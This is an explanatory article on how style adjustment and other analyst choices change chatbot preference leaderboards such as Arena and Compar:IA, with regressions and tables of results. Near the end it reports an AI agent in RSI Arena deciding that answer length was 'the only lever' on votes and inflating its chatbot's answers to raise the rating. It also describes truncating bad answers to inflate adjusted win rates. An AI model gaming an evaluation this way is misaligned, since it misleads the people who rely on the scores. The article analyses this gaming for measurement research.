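# How style adjustment and other analyst choices change what human preference evaluations of chatbots show

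## What does a preference vote measure, and what must the analyst decide?

A human preference evaluation compares chatbots by showing people two answers to the same request and recording which one they prefer. An analyst then turns many such votes into a ranking. The method suits requests with no answer key, such as writing a cover letter or giving advice about a difficult landlord.

The best-known platform of this kind is Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group behind it, launched the site as Chatbot Arena with a post of the same name, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The project later became a company, LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. By 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026), its leaderboard for text conversations covered 427 models (the AI systems that write chatbots' answers) and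 was based on 9,241,799 votes.

### From one battle to a score

Suppose a visitor wants to get red wine out of a wool rug and types the question, called the prompt, into the site. Two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can put follow-up questions to the same pair, then votes for the better answer. A voter who cannot choose may call a tie or, according to LMArena, decide that neither answer is good enough. This exchange is called a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *FAQ* says that the official ranking counts only votes cast before the reveal and excludes comparisons in which the visitor picked the two models by name.

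The basic ranking uses very little of this, only the names of the two models and the verdict. It leaves out the reason for the verdict. Our visitor may have preferred the left answer because it was correct, because it was a numbered list, or because the right answer opened with a lecture about household chemicals. The visitor also probably voted before trying either remedy on the rug. A vote therefore measures which of two answers one person liked better when reading them, on a prompt that person chose.

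To get from verdicts to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot model a single number, its strength. The idea is older than computers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. On Arena's scale, where S is a model's Arena score, the formula is:

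P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 1500 means nothing by itself. Score differences convert to expected win rates as follows, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of wins for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% |
| 45 points | 56% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
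| 400 points | 91% |

The small gaps in the table come from the real leaderboard. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was thirtieth with 1482. Ranks make these differences look far larger than they are, since the formula gives the top model only about 51 wins in 100 battles against the runner-up and about 56 in 100 against the thirtieth-place model.

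In the Bradley–Terry regression, each battle is one row of data, with +1 in one model's column, −1 in its opponent's and zeros everywhere else. The software then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Two models that have never met still get comparable scores because they have faced common opponents. The 2023 site used Elo ratings, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once. Another reason for choosing it, according to Arena's FAQ, is that an analyst can easily add other columns to the regression.

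The Bradley–Terry model describes all 90,951 possible pairs of the 427 models with only 426 free numbers. To do so, it must assume one consistent order of strength. As Fang and colleagues point out, this assumption fails when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model that wins on programming and loses on poetry also gets a single score, which depends on how much of each visitors happened to ask for.

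### How certain is a rank?

A different sample of visitors would have produced somewhat different scores, so Arena prints a confidence interval beside each one. The ranking code that the company released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes 95% intervals. If Arena could collect the votes afresh many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would give. More votes narrow the interval. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,262 votes, had an interval of ±10 points, while Gemini 4 Argon, with 27,193 votes, had one of ±5. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard.

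When models' intervals overlap, their ranks are uncertain too. Arena reports this uncertainty as a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank a model could have. Arena defines the best rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have a top above the bottom of the model's own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

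Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how wide a model's rank spread can get. In mid-November 2026 Arena listed it 24th with a score of 1485 ± 10, an interval from 1475 to 1495. Eight models had intervals wholly above 1495, so its best possible rank was 9th. Forty-nine models, including those eight, had intervals that reached above 1475, so its worst possible rank was 50th. An OpenAI model one place higher had the same rounded score but 43,925 votes to Kimi's 3,995, and its rank spread was narrower, from 13th to 34th. A week later Kimi K3.1 Pro had dropped five places, a change well within the noise.

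These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which votes happened to be collected. They don't cover the choice of analysis method, so a second analyst who handles the same votes differently can get scores that differ by more than the printed ± margin.

### The decisions between votes and ranking

Arena's own record of its methods, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, is a good place to see how many decisions there are, since the company has revised most of them. An analyst who starts from the raw votes has to settle at least these:

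- Whether to adjust for style features, and which ones. LMSYS (2024) added answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression, so as to estimate strengths as if styles were equal. Analysts differ because some regard layout as decoration and others regard a well-organized answer as a better answer.
- Which prompts to keep. The full mix reflects what visitors type, while a narrower set may sit closer to the use an analyst cares about, at a cost in precision: when Arena counts only conversations of several turns, the top model is left with 605 votes and an interval of ±25.
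- Which votes to discard as unreliable. Arena drops surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10% of votes), conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%) and the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Nobody can observe carelessness directly, so any rule that catches it will also throw out some honest votes.
- How to score ties. Early Arena code, which a user quotes in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, gives each side half a win both for "tie" and for "both bad", though two excellent answers and two useless ones are hardly the same event. An analyst can also drop ties, which in Arena's mid-November data removes roughly a quarter of the votes and stretches the gap between 1st and 100th place from 87 points to 113.
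- How much each rater should count. Anyone may vote on Arena as often as they like, so equal weight per vote gives the most say to the keenest visitors; post-stratification would reweight groups of raters to match a target population, but analysts may disagree about which population that should be.
- Whether to reweight pairs of models that meet unusually often. One analyst may want every matchup to have equal influence, another may want the narrowest intervals the data allow.

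Some pairs of models meet more often than others on Arena, because the site shows new and leading models more frequently and retired models stop collecting votes. In July 2025 Arena began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. Suppose models A and B have met 10,000 times, and A and C 500 times. Under strict inverse weighting, each A–C vote counts twenty times as much as an A–B vote, so the two matchups have the same total influence on the scores.

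If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, either set of weights would lead to the same strengths given enough votes. But real preferences do not fit one consistent order, so the fitted scores are a compromise between matchups, and the weights determine how much each matchup counts. The drawback is that the scores now depend heavily on a few votes in rare pairings. Arena reported wider confidence intervals after the change, and more ties in the rankings as a result.

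Analysts face new decisions as the platform changes. Since March 2026, Arena has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. When it counted those votes in May, it found that voters favored the answer on the left and also favored models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for each bias by adding a column to the regression, the method LMSYS had used for style. Few people would argue that an answer is better because it appears on the left, so correcting for position is uncontroversial. The right choice was less obvious in August 2025, when, according to the changelog, Arena did not apply style adjustment to its leaderboard for web-search answers because style appeared to affect votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

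Even if each of the six decisions had only two defensible options, there would be 64 complete sets of choices, or specifications. A published leaderboard is the result of one of them. Multiverse analysis runs every reasonable specification on the same votes to measure how much the results depend on which one the analyst chooses.

### What is the analysis trying to estimate?

Better data could settle some of these disagreements, but others persist because the analysts are estimating different things. In statistics, the exact quantity an analysis tries to estimate is called the estimand, and an everyday example shows why analysts must define it first.

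Suppose an analyst wants to know whether walking to work lowers blood pressure. A natural estimand is the difference between a town's average blood pressure if everyone walked to work and its average if everyone drove. Comparing today's walkers with today's drivers will not give that number, because younger people walk more and have lower blood pressure anyway. Age is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the analyst should adjust for it. Body weight is instead a mediator, a step through which the cause produces the outcome, because walking reduces weight and lower weight reduces blood pressure. Comparing only walkers and drivers of equal weight removes that part of the benefit, leaving only the effect walking has apart from its effect on weight.

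An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from a regression's output. Age and weight are both columns in the data, so the analyst has to know from elsewhere which case each one belongs to.

Whether to adjust for answer length depends on why a model's answers are long. A model with more knowledge may explain more, and voters may prefer it for the fuller explanation. Length is then a mediator, and adjusting for it removes some real merit from the comparison. Or a developer may have trained a model to write at length regardless of content, in which case length confounds the comparison of content. A 100-point gap means a 64% chance of winning in both the raw and adjusted rankings, but the raw ranking estimates that chance with styles as they are, while the adjusted ranking estimates it with the measured styles made equal.

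### Why this matters for safety

Leaderboard positions matter commercially. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) observed that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on these scores. The votes also influence how models are developed. Arena states in *How It Works* that it shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models. Its testing policy lets a developer try several variants of an unreleased model on the site and receive both the results and conversation data.

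The link to training is even closer in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for shaping a chatbot's behavior. Developers collect pairwise judgments like Arena's and fit a formula to them. Fang and colleagues show that this is also the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If people vote for flattery, or for confident mistakes they didn't notice, the chatbot will learn to produce them.

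Researchers use preference votes as evidence about safety, including whether people penalize a model for refusing a dangerous request, reward sycophancy or catch errors. Votes are attractive for this because they are numerous and the prompts come from real users. But the results also depend on the analyst's choices. For example, refusals tend to be short. If voters also tend to prefer longer answers, a regression that omits answer length will count some of the general dislike of short answers as dislike of refusals. Including length will give a smaller estimate of the refusal penalty from the same votes.

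## How does an adjustment for length, formatting or tone work?

Style adjustment follows an old method from sports statistics. Home teams win more often than their strength alone would predict, so statisticians add a column to the data showing which side played at home, then estimate the teams' strengths and the home advantage together. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to a statistics package, covers home advantage and other effects that depend on the contest rather than the player. An analyst of chatbot battles can treat a longer answer as the same kind of advantage.

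LMSYS brought the method to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 with *Does style matter?* The adjusted ranking has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Adding style to the regression

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the Arena formula into a simple difference:

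ln(odds that A beats B) = (S_A − S_B) × ln(10)/400

Style adjustment adds one term for each style feature:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (S_A − S_B) × ln(10)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and is positive when A has more of it. Each coefficient γ is the amount by which one unit of that difference changes the log-odds.

The software fits the style coefficients and the strengths together. For each battle, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual vote, and it chooses the coefficients and strengths that minimize the average over all battles. When two answers match on every measured feature, each z is zero and so are the style terms, so the formula gives the chance of winning at equal style.

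Suppose models A and B meet in 2,000 battles. In half of them, their answers are equally long, and A wins 539 of 1,000. In the other half, A's answer is longer by one unit of z, and A wins 600 of 1,000. A wins 57% of all battles, which gives it a raw lead of 49 points. The log-odds of A winning are 0.156 in the equal-length half and 0.405 in the other half. The adjusted regression treats the difference, 0.249, as the coefficient for length and converts the remaining 0.156 into a lead of 27 points. The adjustment leaves A ahead but removes more than 20 points that came from battles in which it wrote more.

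This works only because the length gap between A and B varies. If A's answers had always been longer by the same amount, no calculation on this pair could have separated A's strength from the effect of its length. Much the same is true with hundreds of models. A model's estimated strength includes the effect of its fixed habits, so the coefficients come mainly from how the same models' answers vary from one battle to the next. The analyst then uses those coefficients to correct for lasting differences between models, assuming that voters respond to these differences as they do to the variation between battles.

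In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured how much accounting for model strengths changes the estimate, using votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site that runs battles much as Arena does. A typical-sized advantage in bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression left out model strengths, and 11.0% higher odds when it included them. Much of the apparent reward for bold text arose because popular models use a lot of it.

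### Turning two answers into one number

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and analysts usually measure length in tokens too. A plain difference in tokens has an obvious weakness. An answer of 500 tokens is about as long as one of 520, while an answer of 20 tokens is half as long as one of 40, yet both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the sum:

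(A − B) / (A + B)

For 500 against 520 this gives −20/1020, or about −0.02. For 20 against 40 it gives −20/60, or about −0.33. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

The analyst then standardizes each feature's values by subtracting their average over all battles and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the two examples would become about −0.07 and −1.1. A value of 1 now means a typical-sized gap for that feature, so the analyst can compare the coefficients for length and headers.

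The ratio gives odd results for features that many answers lack. Comparing one bold phrase with none gives 1, the largest possible value, and so does comparing thirty with none. When neither answer has any bold text, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and Huang and colleagues enter a zero.

An earlier method measured the length gap differently. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked on a benchmark in which an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Their length term was:

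tanh((length_A − length_B) / standard deviation of that difference)

Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out toward −1 and 1. If the standard deviation were 400 tokens, a 20-token gap would count as 0.05 whether the answers had 500 and 520 tokens or 20 and 40. A lead of 1,000 tokens would count as 0.99 and a lead of 2,000 as 1.00, so extra length beyond a certain point makes almost no difference.

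Dubois and colleagues also gave every model its own length coefficient and added a term for the difficulty of each instruction. They then computed the win rate with the length term set to zero. To test the adjustment, they asked models for brief or detailed answers. The baseline model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the request, while its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

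If the regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, a developer could inflate a model's adjusted win rate by cutting its bad answers down to a few characters and leaving its good answers alone. The model would then lose whenever its answers were short, so the regression would predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 answers, a raw win rate of 3.7% became an adjusted rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

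LMSYS applied the approach to human votes rather than AI judgments, but used one length coefficient for all models. LMSYS called length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues called it an undesirable mediator, but their regressions look much alike.

### How much does each feature count?

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four of its features, with the three formatting features alone, and with length alone. The coefficients were:

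| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

With a coefficient of 0.249, each standard deviation of extra relative length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. In Arena points, that advantage is 0.249 × 400/ln(10), or about 43, which is nearly the whole gap between first and thirtieth place in late November 2026. The same conversion gives about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text.

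The coefficient for lists depends on whether the regression includes length, so its small value here does not show that voters hardly care about lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient on the same votes was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Answers with many list items also tend to be long, and a regression without a length column attributes part of the length advantage to the lists.

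Even a modest tendency for lists and length to go together can more than triple the coefficient for lists when length is left out. If an answer with one standard deviation more lists is also longer by s standard deviations, leaving length out should raise the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to about 0.031 + 0.249 × s, where 0.249 is the coefficient for length. Reaching 0.111 requires an s of about 0.32. This rule is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate here. Leaving out the formatting features barely changes the coefficient for length, from 0.249 to 0.267, because their own coefficients are so small.

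The French votes show the same overlap among formatting features. Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,113 battles to fit each of five features alone and then all five together. An increase of one standard deviation in headers was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning when headers were the only style feature, and 9.1% higher odds in the joint regression. The estimate fell from 16.8% to 6.6% for lists and from 27.0% to 19.0% for bold text. On the slightly smaller set of battles with complete measurements, adding length and several measures of language reduced the estimate for bold text from 20.4% to 11.0%.

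With fewer votes, the division of credit among overlapping features becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors then compared the results in battles. The agents trained the chatbots further and the researchers held a second round. Both times they estimated coefficients for Arena's four features, from 795 votes and then from 1,096:

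| Feature | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Voters seem to have favored bold text in the first round but not in the second, though the intervals are wide (0.030 to 0.445 for bold in the first round, −0.162 to 0.164 in the second). The combined effect of the four features is much steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four gains 0.68 in log-odds in the first round and 0.73 in the second, or about 118 and 126 points. The votes therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the reward for a long, heavily formatted answer, but a poor estimate of how much each feature contributes. That split hardly affects the adjusted score of a model whose length and formatting rise together, but it matters for a model with an unusual combination, such as one that writes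 long answers in plain paragraphs.

### Tone and emoji

By 2025 many new models had become noticeably more cheerful. That April, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended Arena's adjustment to emoji and tone under the name sentiment control.

Emoji are easy to count, but to measure tone, the researchers had another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five categories. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger and sarcasm. The researchers told the model to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so that a calm answer about a funeral would still count as neutral.

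Chen and colleagues fitted the new features once alongside length and formatting and once without them:

| Feature | With length and formatting | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Every answer has exactly one tone label, so only the differences between the tone coefficients are meaningful. These differences are mostly in the expected direction. Voters favored warm answers over neutral ones and neutral answers over mildly negative ones. The coefficient for a very positive tone is almost 50% larger when the regression leaves out length and formatting, which suggests that enthusiastic answers also tend to be long or heavily formatted. Emoji contributed almost nothing. Length still had the largest coefficient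 in the full regression, at 0.238.

The raw win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time (equivalent to a gap of 100 points) and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates do not account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. The units may also differ, because a step from neutral to very positive is not necessarily one standard deviation.

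As an exception to the pattern, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because of prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a rude answer. A single coefficient for rudeness averages these battles with those where a chatbot was rude without being asked to be.

When the researchers adjusted for tone, emoji, length and formatting together, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

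### Choices inside the method

Two analysts can both report a "style-adjusted" ranking after adjusting the votes in rather different ways. The choice of features matters most, because the method accepts anything an analyst can measure. LMSYS suggested that the features might even include common words associated with refusal. A style coefficient would then absorb part of the penalty voters give models for refusing, so a ranking meant to remove the effect of decoration would also remove part of voters' reaction to safety behavior.

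Other platforms have included features that are borderline cases of style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Its users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time lowers the scores of slow models, including those that spend time reasoning before they answer. Zilinskas and colleagues included vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. Each standard deviation increase in variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text in the same regression. The researchers point out that varied vocabulary can also come from specific, well-informed content.

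The published methods differ in how they measure the gap between answers as well:

| Source | Features | Measure of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Length | tanh curve, with one coefficient per model |
| LMSYS | Length, headers, bold, lists | Difference divided by sum |
| Chen and colleagues | The same four, emoji, five tones | Extension of the LMSYS method |
| Scale AI | Length, one count of all formatting, loading time | Plain difference |
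| Zilinskas and colleagues | Five formatting features, length, language measures | Plain difference, standardized |

Coefficients from different rows are not comparable, since one unit means something different in each.

A few extreme battles can also dominate an estimate based on plain differences. An answer with 200 bold phrases has a large influence when most have fewer than ten. Zilinskas and colleagues capped each difference at the 1st and 99th percentiles in some of their regressions, replacing more extreme values with the value at the cap. The estimate for bold text was 22.3% higher odds of winning per standard deviation with capping and 19.0% without. It rose even though capping shrinks the standard deviation, so each unit covers fewer bold phrases. Without capping, the most heavily formatted answers apparently made the estimate understate the benefit of ordinary amounts of bold.

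An analyst must also decide whether one coefficient per feature is enough for every kind of battle. In the French data, code blocks had no detectable association with winning overall, but they were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding requests and 6.1% lower odds in writing requests. These associations largely cancelled out in the pooled figure. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds when the user had sent one message and 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. Extra length was associated with a much larger increase in the odds among short answers (44.6%) than among long ones (6.3%).

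Coefficients can also change sign between platforms. *GeoArena* (2025), which collects votes on AI models' geographic reasoning about images, found a strong preference for longer responses (0.526) but negative coefficients for headers (−0.153) and emphasis (−0.117). Applying Arena's positive coefficients to GeoArena would lower a model's score for using headers, which voters there already disliked.

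Separate coefficients for each task would fit voters better, but each estimate would rest on fewer battles. Zilinskas and colleagues had 44,870 battles for requests to explain something but only 1,472 for mathematics, and the uncertainty interval for every formatting feature in mathematics included zero. They labeled tasks using keyword rules that nobody had validated on these data, and about a third of the prompts fell under "other". A single pooled coefficient gives steadier estimates but corrects too much in some battles and too little in others.

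## How far do rankings move when style is adjusted for?

Style adjustment usually leaves the broad order of models intact, but it can move a single model by twenty places or more. The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, a site that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed the data the site released in July 2026. They kept the 137,293 French-language battles in which the voter picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models that appeared in at least 100 of them.

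Users of the site can keep chatting after they vote, and did so in 11.2% of these battles. To measure only text that the voter had seen, the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood at the time of the vote and removed hidden reasoning, the working notes that some models write before they answer.

The site picked both models at random in 72% of battles, and the user chose them in another 19%. Arena leaves user-chosen pairs out of its official ranking, but including them here made little difference. With random pairs alone, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 20.2% higher odds of winning, compared with 19.0% across all battles.

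### The French formatting estimates

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer leads by one standard deviation on a feature. Each column comes from a regression that also includes the models' strengths.

| Feature | Fitted alone | All five together | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
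| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. On those battles, the increase in odds associated with bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0%, equivalent to a drop from about 32 points to 18 on the Arena scale. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Lists appeared to help when fitted alone, but their final estimate was too small to distinguish from zero.

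The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects that had at least 2,500 battles, ranging from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics and government, though the intervals for three of the smaller subjects included zero. Sorting the prompts by task gave one negative estimate, −11.8% for translation, where there is little reason to emphasize anything, but its interval also included zero.

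### From third place to twenty-fourth

Zilinskas and colleagues first adjusted the ranking for the five formatting features alone. The adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the raw ones, where 1 would mean that the two sets lay exactly on a straight line. Some models nevertheless moved a long way:

| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| mistral-medium-2508 | 2 | 15 |
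| mistral-large-2512 | 3 | 24 |
| mistral-small-2603 | 9 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
| gpt-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |
| qwen-3-8b | 80 | 102 |

The two results are compatible because a correlation mostly reflects the large differences between the best and worst models, while ranks depend on the small differences between neighbors. When two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the second set scatters around the best-fitting line by √(1 − r²) times its own standard deviation. For an r of 0.985, that is 17%. If the standard deviation of the ratings were 100 points, a typical model would be 17 points off the line. That is very little compared with the distance from top to bottom, but on Arena's list for late November 2026, only 45 points separated first place from thirtieth, or about a point and a half per place. A shift of 17 points there would move a model past about eleven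 others, and a shift of 34 points would move it past more than twenty.

Correlations close to 1 also make large differences look small. On the battles with complete measurements, the raw ratings correlated at 0.967 with ratings adjusted for formatting and at 0.931 with ratings adjusted for formatting, length and language. By the same formula, these correlations correspond to scatter of 25% and 37% of a standard deviation. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and mistral-large-2512 fell 33, while gpt-5.3 rose 43 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 rose 34.

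The formatting adjustment lowered the ratings of models that format heavily relative to those that format lightly. The correlation between a model's average amount of formatting and its change in rating was −0.98. The change was statistically significant for 87 of the 116 models. A change can be significant even when each rating has a wide interval, because both ratings come from the same votes and much of the sampling error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The researchers did not test the changes in rank, and a model's new rank still has the kind of uncertainty that Arena's rank spreads describe.

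For someone choosing between two models, the adjustment usually makes no difference. The raw and formatting-adjusted ratings put different models ahead in 7,273 of the 137,113 battles in the formatting analysis, or 5.3%. The adjustment matters far more to someone who reads only the top of the leaderboard. Compar:IA's live site shows the adjusted ranking by default and lets visitors switch the adjustment off. On 27 July 2026, switching it off moved GPT-5.3 from 1st to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 from 28th to 2nd. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 4th either way.

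GPT-5.3 gained 18 places in the research data when only formatting was adjusted for. It moved much further on the live site, possibly because the adjustment there covers length as well as formatting. The live site also had more votes, and its vote count included ties. The size of a move doesn't show whether the new position is more accurate, and comparisons with outside benchmarks did not settle which ranking tracks ability better.

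### Longer conversations

About 89% of the French votes came after a single message from the user. In those battles, using one standard deviation more bold text than the opponent added about 46 points, compared with 12 in longer conversations. The table shows how much each feature raised the odds of winning.

| Feature | One user message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 30.1% | 7.4% |
| Headers | 11.1% | 6.8% |
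| Lists | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Code blocks | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Emoji | 2.4% | 6.0% |

With length and language added to the regression, Zilinskas and colleagues still found a drop for bold text, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The estimate for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%, and the difference could be chance. The researchers suggest that bold text and headers work as signposts, which help most when a voter has little else to judge by. After several messages, the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections.

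That explanation is plausible but untested. Users chose whether to continue, and they may have done so because the task was harder or the first answers disappointed them. A different mix of subjects does not seem to explain the gap for bold text, since letting the estimates vary by subject did not change it.

Whatever the cause, a single coefficient for all conversations mostly reflects the short ones. With the same cap on extreme values, the pooled estimate of the advantage from bold text was about 35 points. An analyst who applied it to long conversations would deduct about 35 points for an advantage of about 12. A leaderboard for longer conversations therefore needs its own coefficients, although only 11% of the French votes could help estimate them.

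### Three other platforms

Scale AI collected the votes for its SEAL Showdown leaderboard inside a chat application, which occasionally invited users to compare the model they were already talking to with a challenger, with both names hidden. The regression controls for any advantage the current model might have, as well as for length, formatting and loading time. Scale AI published the direction of each style effect and the resulting ranks, but no coefficients. Its raw figures suggest that length mattered a great deal. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

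The table shows where five of the 13 models ranked in September 2025 under different adjustments.

| Model | Raw | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

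The effects of the separate adjustments do not add up to the effect of adjusting for all three features together. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell five places when Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, but only one when it adjusted for all three. Long answers also take longer to load, so a regression that omits length probably attributes some of length's effect to loading time. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text without formatting marks, rose four places after the adjustment for formatting, but the other two adjustments cancelled the gain. An analyst who looked only at the combined adjustment would conclude that style hardly mattered for o3.

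Doctors and other clinicians might be expected to care less about layout. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, gathered 1,571 votes on 12 models from 357 of them, who asked their own medical questions. The researchers checked the credentials of users in the United States. Their regression used the difference divided by the sum for length and formatting, with an extra column for whether an answer cited sources:

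| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

The clinicians appear to like bold text and dislike lists, but this may be partly due to how the researchers counted the two. They counted a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk came before a space. Bold text in this markup ends with two asterisks, usually followed by a space, so a literal search would count many bold phrases as list items too. When two counts overlap that much, a regression can easily give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. The sum of the two coefficients is safer to interpret. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both counts gained 0.232 in log-odds, or about 40 points.

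Wu and colleagues conclude that style does not significantly affect the ranking, citing a correlation of 0.96 between raw and adjusted ratings. By the formula above, that correlation implies a scatter of 28%, more than the French formatting adjustment produced. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 46 points and fell from first to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but did not move up in rank, because the next model was too far ahead. Most ratings had intervals of 30 to 70 points on either side, so the new order at the top could easily be due to chance.

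RSI Arena is a clearer case of large changes in score with small changes in rank. Huang and colleagues compared ten chatbots trained by AI agents with a reference chatbot, NVIDIA Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. When the first-round ratings were adjusted for length, lists, headers and bold text, none of the 11 chatbots moved more than two places. NVIDIA Instruct fell from 1182 to 1094, and the best of the ten, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fell from 1161 to 1095. The gap between the best and worst of the ten shrank from 365 points to 208, but the worst, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stayed last despite gaining 91 points.

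Between the rounds, each agent saw the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes. The DeepSeek-trained chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its raw rating rose 305 points, from 386 below NVIDIA Instruct to 81 below. After style adjustment, the gain was 172 points, or 44% smaller. Some of the 133 points removed may have reflected real improvement, since a 61-token answer often leaves out things the user needs.

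### Why the coefficients are not comparable

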